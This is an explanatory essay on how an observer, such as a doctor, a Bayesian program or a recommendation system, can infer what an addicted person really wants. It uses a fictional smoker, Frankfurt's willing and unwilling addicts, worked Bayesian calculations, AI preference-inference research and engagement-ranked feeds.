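### Frankfurt's three addicts

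The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such people in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, reprinted with an essay of his own. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something, such as smoke, a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire about which of one's desires to have or to act on. He imagines three drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and give in to it every time:

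- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants his desire to abstain to win. He tries everything he can think of and always fails.
- The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he has no view about which should win. He can plan carefully how to get the drug without ever asking himself whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.
- The willing addict is "altogether delighted with his condition". If his craving began to fade, he would do what he could to bring it back.

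An observer could not tell these three apart from a record of their drug use, or even from a perfect understanding of the craving, which is the same in all of them. Similarly, an observer who had somehow proved that Dana's β is 0.6 would still not know whether she would like to be rid of her present bias or thinks evenings are for enjoying.

Real cravings are probably weaker than the ones in the example. Pickard argues in *Craving for drugs* that craving is not irresistible, drawing on science, philosophy and addicts' own accounts. Dana went without on ten evenings, so her attitude to the craving could make some difference to what she does.

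Wanting to have a craving is also different from wanting it to determine what you do. Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. Conversely, a rational addict, like the 60/40/65 smoker with a discount factor of 0.75, may wish she had no craving and still want it to determine what she does tonight, because she would lose too much by quitting.

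| | Wants the craving to win tonight | Wants it to lose tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Glad to have the craving | Willing addict | Frankfurt's curious doctor |
| Would rather not have it | Rational addict who finds quitting too costly | Unwilling addict |

The wanton addict is not in the table because he has no view on either question. Dana says she wants to stop, which puts her in the bottom row, but her doctor still can't tell which column she belongs in.

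### Rankings of rankings

Watson notes that Richard Jeffrey drew a similar distinction in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). The economist Amartya Sen, in *Rational Fools* (1977), proposed that people can rank whole preference rankings from better to worse. If ">" means "ranks above", and Dana's β is 0.6, she has two rankings:

Evening: smoking > not smoking

Morning: not smoking > smoking

If Dana is a willing addict, she prefers her evening ranking to her morning one, meaning that she would rather act on it. If she is an unwilling addict, she prefers the morning ranking. If she is a wanton, she has each ranking in turn and no preference between them. Smoking is worth 2.2 to her on the evening ranking, and −1.8 on the morning one if it counts the pleasure and the harm in full. So an observer who understands her craving perfectly could still be wrong by 4 about what an evening's smoking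 is worth to her.

Sen's idea is more useful when there are more than two options. Suppose Dana can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or nothing, which gives six possible rankings. She now acts on cigarette > gum > nothing. She would most like to act on nothing > gum > cigarette, but would settle for gum > cigarette > nothing if she couldn't manage that. A doctor who knew only that she was an unwilling addict might urge her to go without nicotine, when she would do better with gum.

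The doctor can look for evidence of which ranking she prefers to act on, for example by asking whether she would take a pill that ended the craving for good, without withdrawal. A willing addict would refuse. Like the survey question about painless quitting, this question can't distinguish an unwilling addict from a rational one who objects only to the pain of quitting, but offering her a locked box can help.

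A chance event can also test whether an addict is willing. Suppose a heavy cold ruins the taste of cigarettes for a week and Dana's craving fades. A willing smoker might try a stronger brand to bring the craving back, while an unwilling one might use the week to throw out her ashtrays.

### Is the higher desire just another desire?

In *Free Agency*, Watson objects that a second-order desire is still only a desire. To add one to a conflict "is just to increase the number of contenders". A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires does. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, she may need a fourth-order desire for the same reason.

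Frankfurt anticipated the regress and answered that it stops when a person commits herself decisively to one of her desires, because she then has no further question to ask. Watson thinks this answer is either arbitrary or an admission that the commitment matters rather than the level of the desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks the solution seems makeshift.

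Frankfurt tried again in later essays, which Rostbøll examines in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004). In one, Frankfurt compares committing to a desire with checking a sum. Someone could keep checking the total forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once he has no remaining doubt. In another, Frankfurt describes a wholehearted person as one who is satisfied with her higher desires, meaning that she has no interest in changing them. This satisfaction is not a further desire, so it needs no further approval. But Rostbøll replies that it makes a free person look very much like a wanton, who also has no interest in changing. We also need to know how the person came to be satisfied.

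This objection matters in practice because some people lose interest in change after failing too often. *Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) cites the philosophers Matthews and Kennett, who think many addicts give up in this way. These addicts have much the same idea of a good life as other people, but don't think they can have it. A smoker who has failed six times and stopped thinking about quitting may seem satisfied when she is in fact resigned, and a doctor who recorded her as willing would be seriously mistaken.

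Watson instead distinguishes valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in it. On this account, a person's values are the aims and principles she would defend as part of a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. Dana's doctor could then ask her what sort of evenings she thinks are worth having, and would not need to ask which desires she wants to have.

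Watson accepts, however, that people can value some of their appetites. People value a good dinner partly because they get hungry, and many would feel they had lost something if a capsule permanently ended their hunger. He adds that smoking after a fine meal must seem incomprehensible to anyone who has never craved tobacco. Dana could value her evening craving in the same way. If she does, an observer who subtracts the craving to find her real values will miss one of them.

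### Shame, craving and mixed feelings

Dana may want to be rid of her craving only because she is ashamed of it. Watson gives the example of a woman who was raised to believe that divorce is always wrong. She may feel guilty about leaving her marriage even though she sees no reason to stay. People express guilt in moral language, so it can sound like a judgment they hold even when they disagree with it. Dana's wish is probably more than guilt if she can name things she would gain by stopping, such as being able to run for a bus. If she can say only that smoking is a dirty habit, her wish may be only guilt.

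Observers can add their own bias. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* reports experiments with 3,620 people, in which participants tended to see someone who became addicted as having departed from a good true self. A doctor with the same tendency will attribute Dana's stated wish to stop smoking to her true self and her stated enjoyment of it to the addiction.

Social pressure can also push people the other way. For *Pleasure and addiction* (2013), philosophers interviewed 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. One said that nobody offers you a shot when you are desperate for one, but everybody does when you have been clean for six months. Some critics think drug users are honest with one another about their pleasure and feign misery with professionals. The interviewers reply that users may have mixed feelings and express different parts of them to different people. A smoker who tells her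 friends outside the pub that she loves smoking may be adjusting what she says to suit them, as much as she does with her doctor an hour later.

Henden describes work by the philosophers Richard Holton and Neil Levy on how craving can change a person's judgment about whether to use a drug. As the chance to use it comes closer, someone who had judged it better to abstain may come to judge that using is better, all things considered. Levy suggests that addicts are especially prone to this because they discount the future so steeply. When such a person uses the drug, she agrees with her craving, unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who fights it. Levy still thinks addiction impairs her autonomy, because she can't carry out the preferences she holds most of the time.

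If Dana's judgment shifts with her craving, she will sound willing at nine in the evening and unwilling at breakfast. A comparison from Watson can help her doctor interpret the two answers. Someone who has just had lunch still thinks it is worth eating when hungry. Likewise, a willing smoker can say at breakfast, without any craving, that tonight's cigarette will be worth it when the craving comes, whereas a smoker whose judgment shifts will say so only during the craving.

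The answer she gives at breakfast isn't always the better one, since calm people tend to predict their cravings badly, as the buprenorphine experiment suggested. Her doctor could ask the morning after a particularly bad evening, when she still remembers it well. Even then, she might underestimate how unpleasant the night was because it is over.

Dana may also be divided about what kind of person she wants to be. Perhaps she wants to be a mother who doesn't smell of smoke, and also a woman who keeps one pleasure for herself. Frankfurt accepts that someone with such an unresolved conflict may have no preference about which of her desires should win. Neither of Dana's rankings would then take priority over the other. Unlike the wanton, she has thought about which desire should win, perhaps for years, but hasn't been able to decide.

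### The case for the willing addict

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think people are too quick to assume that addicts are unwilling. On their liberal account of addiction, which *Pleasure and addiction* describes and criticizes, addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites. They also claim that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying these desires, or whether he acts autonomously when he uses drugs.

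They point out that sugar and gambling change the brain too, and that most people who use drugs heavily have quit by the age of 35, often for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy. They also distrust addicts' claims of helplessness, since most people think the worst thing an addict can do is admit to enjoying it. In the blog post *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) adds that imprudence and poor self-control are not diseases but "features of the human condition".

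Their argument is easier to see in an activity people admire. A mountaineer may lose two fingers to frostbite, miss his children's birthdays and go back the next summer. His friends may call him reckless or selfish, but few would conclude that he climbs against his will. If Dana described her evening cigarette the way he describes his summits, an observer would need some reason beyond the harm to treat her differently.

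Foddy and Savulescu give good reasons not to presume that Dana is unwilling. But their first two claims are only about what we don't know, so they can't justify recording her as willing either. Their doubts about self-reports also apply less well to smokers, because when no interviewer was listening, Dutch smokers were less likely to say they would never quit.

Some people interviewed for *Pleasure and addiction* come close to Frankfurt's willing addict. One man called his two years on heroin among the best of his life and said he would never regret them, though he stopped because of the consequences. A woman called herself a "willing addict" and said she had never wanted to be anything else. The interviewers linked this to her status in her drug-dealing family, where since childhood she had been able to get any prescription drug she wanted.

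Most of the others valued the pleasure of the drug but not an addicted life. Some had always used for pleasure but thought the drug was spoiling their other pleasures in the long run. For another group the pleasure had faded, and a third group said they had never really had any. People in the last two groups often found their own drug use hard to explain. Heavy heroin use disrupts a life far more than smoking does, so there may be more willing addicts among smokers. Even so, only about 8% of smokers in the American survey would start again.

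The woman with the drug-dealing family illustrates Pickard's (2026) point in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine?* that being an addict is a source of value for some people. It organizes their day, supplies most of their friends and gives them a sense of who they are. Members of any group expect certain behavior from one another, and a person who is afraid of losing her place will try to comply, which among addicts means using drugs. She can therefore keep using despite great harm because she can't imagine who she would be if she stopped, even if no craving overpowers her.

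Pickard's evidence includes a study in which the psychologist Robert West asked a group of long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those were still not smoking, while everyone who had said "smoker" had started again. Pickard suggests that calling oneself an ex-smoker makes success more likely, and says that later, larger studies support this. But West's study was informal, and people with milder cravings may have found it easier to call themselves ex-smokers.

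If Dana values identity or company, her doctor can misread her even when she endorses her smoking. Suppose she smokes each evening on the back step with a neighbor she would otherwise hardly see. If she weighs the delayed harm in full, her choice implies a benefit of 12.2, but perhaps 5 of that comes from the company. After subtracting the harm, smoking with the neighbor is worth 2.2 to her, less than the 5 she would get from sitting with the neighbor without a cigarette. She may sincerely defend her evenings on the step and still be better off without the cigarette, provided the neighbor would come anyway.

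Henden agrees with Foddy and Savulescu that many addicts are probably willing. He cites an American estimate that 21.1 million people in 2006 needed treatment for drug or alcohol use but weren't getting it, and that only 4.5% of them felt they needed it. This is weak evidence of willingness, since a person can want to stop without wanting treatment. But Henden denies that willing addicts are always autonomous. Many people with severe addictions use drugs to manage emotions they can't otherwise control, and over time this use can become central to their idea of a good life. They then take drugs because they truly want to, but their emotional difficulties have shaped what they want.

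A value's origin alone can't discredit it. A man who took up running to get through a divorce may love running ten years later, and we would still consider that love his own. We would learn more by finding out whether Dana still wanted her cigarette once she had another way to calm down after a bad day.

### Is there one latent utility to find?

So far, the observer has assumed that Dana has a real ranking to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people generally have one. When someone's choices are inconsistent, many economists treat the inconsistency as a mistake and try to work out what she would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach, called preference purification, assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell,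 and that nobody has explained how such an agent would arrive at its preferences.

Their example is Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but the intelligence of Einstein, a vast memory and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows everything about the taste of the cake and the health benefits of the fruit. If this knowledge doesn't determine which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. So Joe may have no hidden preference that perfect reasoning would reveal.

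Some choices are plainly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same electricity are making a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less. A smoker who believes that low-tar cigarettes are harmless is making the same kind of mistake, which better information would correct.

But Dana knows the harm. If she cares more about tonight when tonight arrives, she cannot calculate whether to trust her morning ranking or her evening one. Giving her perfect self-control would not settle this either, because self-control means sticking to one ranking against the pull of the other. An observer has to decide which ranking she should stick to before asking what she would do with more self-control.

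Infante and colleagues concede that a model with two competing systems is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Unlike Joe, who has never tried to stop taking whatever is at the front of the counter, Dana has tried twice to stop smoking, so she seems to treat at least some of her choices as mistakes.

One defense of preference purification, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). Her purified preferences could then be the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent, with no inner agent needed to produce them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't settle Dana's case, because she would be coherent whether she always preferred smoking or never did.

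According to Infante and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Hausman, by contrast, thinks that satisfying people's preferences is usually good evidence of their well-being but isn't what well-being consists of. In their reply to his comments, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. On his view, Dana's doctor could ask what would be good for her without finding a single preference ranking behind her choices. But the doctor would then need an account of what is good for people, and Dana might reject it.

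A more modest approach is to keep the comparisons that stay the same in all conditions and leave the rest open. Bernheim and Rangel proposed such a criterion in later work on welfare. Infante and colleagues call it rather unhelpful because it doesn't rank options when people's choices between them vary, but Dana's doctor can still use it. With a β of 0.6, and leaving withdrawal aside, Dana would rather never smoke than always smoke, even in the evening. The doctor can record that as a definite preference, and record a range from −1.8 to +2.2 for tonight's cigarette.

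### What to ask, and when

Dana's answers can depend on whether she is craving, who she is with and her last attempt to quit, so her doctor should choose when to ask each question as carefully as how to word it.

| Question for Dana | When to ask it | How to interpret the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would you take a pill that ended the craving for good, without withdrawal? | On a calm morning, and again during a craving | A firm no both times suggests a willing smoker. A yes fits an unwilling smoker, and also a rational one who finds quitting too costly. |
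| Will tonight's cigarette be worth it when the craving comes? | At breakfast, and again just before she lights up | If she says yes both times, she endorses it. If she says yes only in the evening, craving may be changing her judgment. |
| Would you still want to stop if nobody else knew or cared? | In private, away from both family and smoking friends | A no suggests that shame or social pressure lies behind her wish to stop. |
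| What do you miss apart from the cigarette itself? | After several evenings without one | She may name company or a routine that she could keep without smoking. |
| Would you try again if you were sure to succeed? | Some weeks after a failed attempt | If she has stopped trying but says yes, she is probably resigned rather than willing. |

The doctor should avoid asking whether she is "a smoker", at least while she is trying to quit. If Pickard is right about identity, answering "yes" could make the attempt more likely to fail.

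If Dana gives the same answers over several weeks, her doctor has good reason to call her willing or unwilling. If her answers keep changing and she is aware of it, she may have no settled ranking that more questions could uncover. Her doctor should then record both rankings and the circumstances in which she holds each, without choosing one for her.

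## Combining the evidence into a probability for each model

Suppose Dana regrets starting to smoke, has paid to use the locked box, and smokes far less on holiday, away from her usual chair. Each fact fits some models better than others. Her doctor can use Bayes' rule to combine them in six steps:

1. List the models that could explain her behavior.
2. Give each model a prior, so that the priors add up to 1.
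3. Estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if each model were true.
4. Multiply each model's prior by its likelihoods, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.
5. Check whether the models can predict something that did not go into the calculation.
6. Report the probability of every model and what each implies about her values, as well as the average.

The doctor should do the third step before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to pick likelihoods that suit a favorite model.

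### Dana's probabilities

The doctor considers three models: rational addiction with learning, present bias with a β of 0.6, and cue-triggered use with the hot mode active on 85% of evenings. She leaves Dana's 90 evenings out of the calculation because all three models predict them equally well. Her priors slightly favor rational addiction, to give Dana some benefit of the doubt. Like the other numbers in this example, the priors are illustrative.

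| | Rational with learning | Present-biased | Cue-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood: she regrets starting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood: she pays for restraint | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood: she smokes far less where cues are absent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.0048 | 0.0243 | 0.0648 |
| Posterior | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Value of an evening's smoking | +2.2 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

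Regret is likely under every model, since even a careful planner can discover too late that she is prone to addiction. A planner has almost no reason to pay for restraint, but she might do so by mistake or to please the doctor, so the probability is 0.05. Under the other two models it is only 0.3, because many smokers who would benefit from restraint overestimate their self-control. The first two models, in their simplest forms, predict no change in smoking when cues are absent. Smoking less on holiday still has a probability of 0.3 under both, because Dana might do so for another reason, such as a hotel that bans smoking.

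The three products add up to 0.0939, so the posterior for cue-triggered use is 0.0648 / 0.0939, or 0.69. If the doctor weights the value of an evening's smoking under each model by that model's posterior, the expected value is −0.83.

Adding the evidence one piece at a time shows how much each piece matters.

| Evidence included so far | Rational with learning | Present-biased | Cue-triggered | Expected value of an evening's smoking |
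|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.13 |
| Regret | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 | +0.03 |
| Paying for restraint | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.46 | −0.94 |
| Smoking less without cues | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.83 |

If the doctor left out regret, the final expected value would change just slightly, from −0.83 to −0.81. Evidence matters only as much as its likelihood differs between models, and the likelihoods of regret, 0.9 and 0.8, are close. Paying for restraint, by contrast, is six times as likely under the second and third models as under the first.

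The 0.3 for paying is open to dispute. In the studies of smokers that Schilbach lists, only about one in eight accepted a commitment contract. If we used 0.12 instead, the expected value would be −0.62.

If Dana declines restraint instead, the likelihoods for that row become 0.95, 0.7 and 0.7. The posterior is then 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, and the expected value is −0.02. An average this close to zero doesn't mean the cigarette hardly matters to her, because it combines a 30% chance that she gains 2.2 an evening with a 70% chance that she loses either 0.7 or 1.8. When she pays for restraint, the chance that smoking leaves her worse off is 95%. The doctor needs these probabilities as well as the average to decide what to do.

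### The first program of this kind

Evans and colleagues built the first working program of this kind in 2016. Its input is a person's route through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each restaurant has an immediate payoff and a delayed one, so a person can enjoy a donut now and regret it later. The discounting is hyperbolic, as in Skalse and Abate's gym example, but its steepness can differ between people.

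A naive walker sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. She expects to walk past it, but once she is close she goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, discounting and random error, and it allows the walker to be consistent, naive or sophisticated. For each combination, it calculates the probability of the observed route and then applies Bayes' rule. From the naive walker's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

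In another example, the same person ends up at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A program that doesn't model present bias infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as random error. Evans and colleagues' program put the probability that she prefers the cafe at 0.59 ± 0.05. She had taken the longer route to the cafe, and someone who preferred donuts would have had no reason to walk further to avoid them, so the detour is the same kind of evidence as Dana's payment for the box. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues made very noisy choices less probable in the prior.

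They then compared the program with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people rated explanations of the two routes. The participants knew the walker was familiar with the restaurants, and they had already seen signs that she preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it.

In the second experiment, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about a nearer store, or liked one branch better than the other. The program also ranked mistaken beliefs and simple preferences above temptation, because temptation produces these routes only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range. The same reasoning applies to Dana, whose doctor doesn't know her exact β or how often cues put her in the hot mode. The doctor should therefore average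 the likelihoods over plausible values of both, because using only the best-fitting values would favor whichever model is easiest to adjust.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three visits, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the program's 59%, but with their margin of 7 points, the result is also consistent with an even split. The first two experiments are better evidence that people make such inferences.

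However, agreement with human judges doesn't show that a program is right. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item, such as a candy. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a rational model. But people's own choices between gambles have a correlation of only 0.48 with the rational choice. People therefore seem to interpret others as more rational than they are, at least when nothing in the situation suggests temptation. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a standard other than human judgment.

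### Programs since then

Most programs that infer preferences still assume rational choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the methods used in economics and AI, and both fields' methods assume that people maximize their expected rewards. The largest published application they know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers' routes probably reveal their preferences fairly well, since few people regret their usual route home.

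Rawat and Rust also describe economic models in which a person whose choices look random is always picking the best option, but for reasons the observer can't fully see. In such a model, Dana had a reason, such as a sore throat, for each of her ten evenings without a cigarette. A doctor who took this view would ask about those evenings before treating them as noise.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), AI assistants learn a user's preferences from a series of choices between flights. The user's preferences stay constant and the choices follow a softmax rule. An assistant could update its beliefs perfectly under those assumptions and still infer from the 90 evenings that Dana likes cigarettes.

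Other programs include a specific human limitation. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behavior to imperfect memory. Its particle filter tracks many candidate explanations and gives more weight to those that predict each new action well. The method assumes that the person and the observer both know how the environment works, which would be a problem with a smoker who misjudges her own cravings. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes a similar approach to attention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still learning to act well, as in the first model on the doctor's list. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's preferences, and that in other cases no method is guaranteed to do so.

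*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to list possible preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each one, and ordinary arithmetic to multiply the probabilities. In one test, a person walked past an open Chinese restaurant until she could see that a Japanese one was closed, then went back and ate Chinese food. The method gave the correct ranking, with Japanese food first, a probability of 48.4%. The same language model gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly.

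A second test is closer to Dana's case. A woman who liked Thai and Indian food ate something else at three of four meals, because she was ill or because of what was available. The method assigned a probability of 37% to her true tastes. The language model alone assigned them 5%, and assigned 62% to a liking for plain or comfort food. But the method had information about what kept her from the food she liked, while nobody can see directly whether a cue has put Dana in the hot mode.

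These results suggest that just asking a chatbot what Dana wants is unwise. The best language model that Liu and colleagues tested interpreted people's choices much as a rational model would, with a correlation of 0.95. The models in their study date from 2024, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer reasoning models also maximize expected gains by default. That finding concerns the models' own choices, and they may interpret other people's choices differently. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models infer preferences from human behavior even when the behavior clearly doesn't indicate any.

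### Evidence counted twice

Suppose the doctor offers Dana a second device, such as a lighter that works only before six, and she pays for that too. If the doctor multiplies again by 0.05, 0.3 and 0.3, the probability of rational addiction falls from 5% to under 1%. But if she took the box to please the doctor, she would probably take the lighter for the same reason.

An observer who becomes almost certain after collecting many similar facts has probably made this mistake. Saying "I regret starting", "I feel addicted" and "I want to stop" may express a single attitude three times. The observer can avoid the mistake by estimating how likely each new fact is under each model, given the facts already counted. If 80% of people who took the box would also take the lighter, whichever model is true of them, the second purchase doesn't change the probability of any model.

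*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) builds this into a program by linking a user's answers through a shared hidden variable, such as the type of person the user is. After one answer, the program assigns a higher probability to certain other answers, so those answers change its estimates less.

The doctor can also count evidence twice, by using it to set the priors and again to compute the likelihoods. If the doctor suspected cues because of Dana's holiday and set the priors accordingly, the likelihoods should not include the holiday.

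### A model missing from the list

Bayes' rule compares only the models on the list, so their probabilities add up to 1 even if none of them is right. Suppose a scan shows that the delayed harm is 12 rather than 10, and Dana then smokes on 97 of the next 100 evenings. All three models predicted that she would smoke less, on about 55, 73 and 86 evenings. The cue model came closest, so the calculation would make the doctor almost certain of it. Yet if the cue model were true, the chance of her smoking on 97 or more evenings would be only about 1 in 4,400.

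The doctor therefore needs to check the fit separately. The bad news may have upset Dana, and she may have smoked more for comfort. None of the three models allows for that, although Hogarth's evidence on mood makes it plausible.

One remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. Suppose the doctor gives it a prior of 10% and reduces the others in proportion. If none of the models is right, the doctor has no idea what to expect, so she assigns each of the three earlier facts a likelihood of 0.5 and treats every number of evenings from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The three facts raise the probability of "none of these" only to 13%, but the 97 evenings then raise it to about 92%, so the doctor should look for another model.

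Language models can help with the search. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short computer programs that might explain someone's behavior. The method then weights the programs by how well they fit the person's past actions and combines the best ones to predict the next action. *AutoToM* (2025) also has a language model propose explanations, and doesn't fix in advance which beliefs and goals they involve. But Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose biased or stereotyped explanations. For example, a language model could propose many models based on stereotypes about weak-willed smokers and still omit the right one.

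The list of models doesn't have to be perfect. When Chan and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, an observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness still did considerably better than one who assumed rational choice with noise.

A good test of a model's fit is whether it predicts behavior in a new situation. Abels and colleagues fitted their model to AI systems in one economic game, and it had some success at predicting the systems' choices in other games. The preferences they measured with standard survey tasks did not consistently predict behavior in the games. Before Dana's next trip, her doctor could likewise write down what each model predicts she will do. A failed prediction counts against a model, but a successful one supports it only if the other models predicted something different.

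The doctor can also show Dana the conclusions. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people see a plain-language statement of what the program would infer after each choice, and can confirm or correct that inference. Dana might read "You would rather have no cigarettes at home" and disagree. The doctor would have to treat her correction as further evidence, with a likelihood under each model, because a naive smoker may reject a true statement about her self-control.

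### One person who fits several models

The posterior of 0.69 is the probability that the cue model describes Dana, assuming that the same model applies every evening. It doesn't mean that cues cause 69% of her smoking. The assumption could be wrong, since she might smoke automatically after work on weeknights but deliberately on Saturdays, when she has time to enjoy it.

The doctor can look for this by repeating the calculation separately for different kinds of evening. If weeknights favor the cue model and Saturdays favor rational addiction, a single posterior for all evenings will be misleading. Letting the model vary from one choice to the next solves this problem. Abels and colleagues do this by estimating how often an AI system considers only the next step of a game and how often it plans to the end.

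The doctor could estimate the value of smoking to Dana separately for weeknights and Saturdays, and might find that only the Saturday cigarette is worth having. But 100 evenings include only about 14 Saturdays, so the Saturday estimate would be imprecise. With enough categories, the doctor could explain every evening in the record without being able to predict new ones, so it is better to choose the categories before looking at the record.

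The doctor also shouldn't discard every evening on which Dana met a cue, because an evening she spent among smokers without lighting up is strong evidence about what she values. Horter and colleagues make a similar point about chatbot training, where giving less weight to every judgment made in a situation that invites bias also gives less weight to the judgments of people who avoided the bias.

### Priors that decide the answer

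The doctor can change the priors to find out how much they matter. In the table, the prior for rational addiction varies, and the remaining probability is split equally between the other two models.

| Prior for rational with learning | Expected value if she pays for restraint | Expected value if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.93 | −0.54 |
| 0.4 | −0.83 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.65 | +0.59 |

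If Dana pays for restraint, the expected value is positive only if the prior for rational addiction is above about 85%. If she declines, the threshold is about 41%, just above the doctor's prior of 40%. In that case, two careful doctors with slightly different priors could see the same evidence and disagree about whether smoking is good for her.

Better priors would help, and researchers are trying to get them from language models. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses language models to estimate a person's preferences before the person has made any choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, lifespan and other respects, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred which life most people preferred in 86–92% of the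 pairs.

That could give the doctor a reasonable first guess about how much people mind losing years of life. But Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether a language model can reveal a particular person's preferences, and Dana may not be typical. A good guess about what most people value also does little to help the doctor judge which model explains her smoking.

The doctor should therefore repeat the calculation with the priors of a colleague who disagrees, and report both results. If one result is positive and the other negative, Dana needs another test for which the models make different predictions. Reminding her of the harm on randomly chosen evenings would be a good test because, of the models in their simplest forms, only the cue model predicts that she will smoke less.

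## Systems that infer wants from compulsive use of apps, gambling and chatbots

Dana's doctor can compare several models before advising her, but an app has to pick videos for millions of people almost instantly, so its designers usually settle on one observation model in advance. The simplest model assumes that people want more of whatever they use.

### Ranking by predicted use

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, published code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports. In the description that X (2026) provides with the code, a program takes a user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts how likely she is to respond to a new post in each of 15 ways. These include clicking on it, watching its video and lingering over it. The program then adds up the predictions:

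score = sum of (weight of each action × chance of that action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. Suppose lingering has a weight of 1 and muting a weight of −20. A post with a 60% chance of lingering and a 1% chance of muting scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it ranks above a post with a 30% chance of lingering and no chance of muting, which scores 0.3. If a user lingers over the first post for five minutes and regrets it, but mutes nobody, she still raises the score of similar posts.

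X's published code reveals only part of how its feed works. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann calls the code less transparent than it first appears, because earlier versions openly showed some built-in preferences, while the current one leaves the selection of posts to a trained model.

If a shop ranked its goods for Dana this way, it would correctly predict that she smokes on 90 evenings in 100 and put cigarettes at the top. An observer who assumed rational addiction would also conclude that she values them, but would have considered the delayed harm, which the ranking formula leaves out. If Dana's β is 0.6, each cigarette the shop sells her leaves her 1.8 worse off and makes the shop more likely to recommend cigarettes again.

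### A user with an impulsive and a reflective part

Even a company that cared only about its users' happiness could make this mistake. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten a whole bowl of chips. The host refills the bowl, while the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

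In their model, a user looks at posts or videos one at a time. Her reflective part gets an average value of m from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a chance q that it is still interested. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. Her impulsive part doesn't weigh any of this. With probability p, an item makes her go on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. On average,

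items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (m − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers the items she views after she has had enough. Unless the table gives another value, m is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Content | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
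| Not moreish, but holds her interest longer (q = 0.89) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Moreish (p = 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

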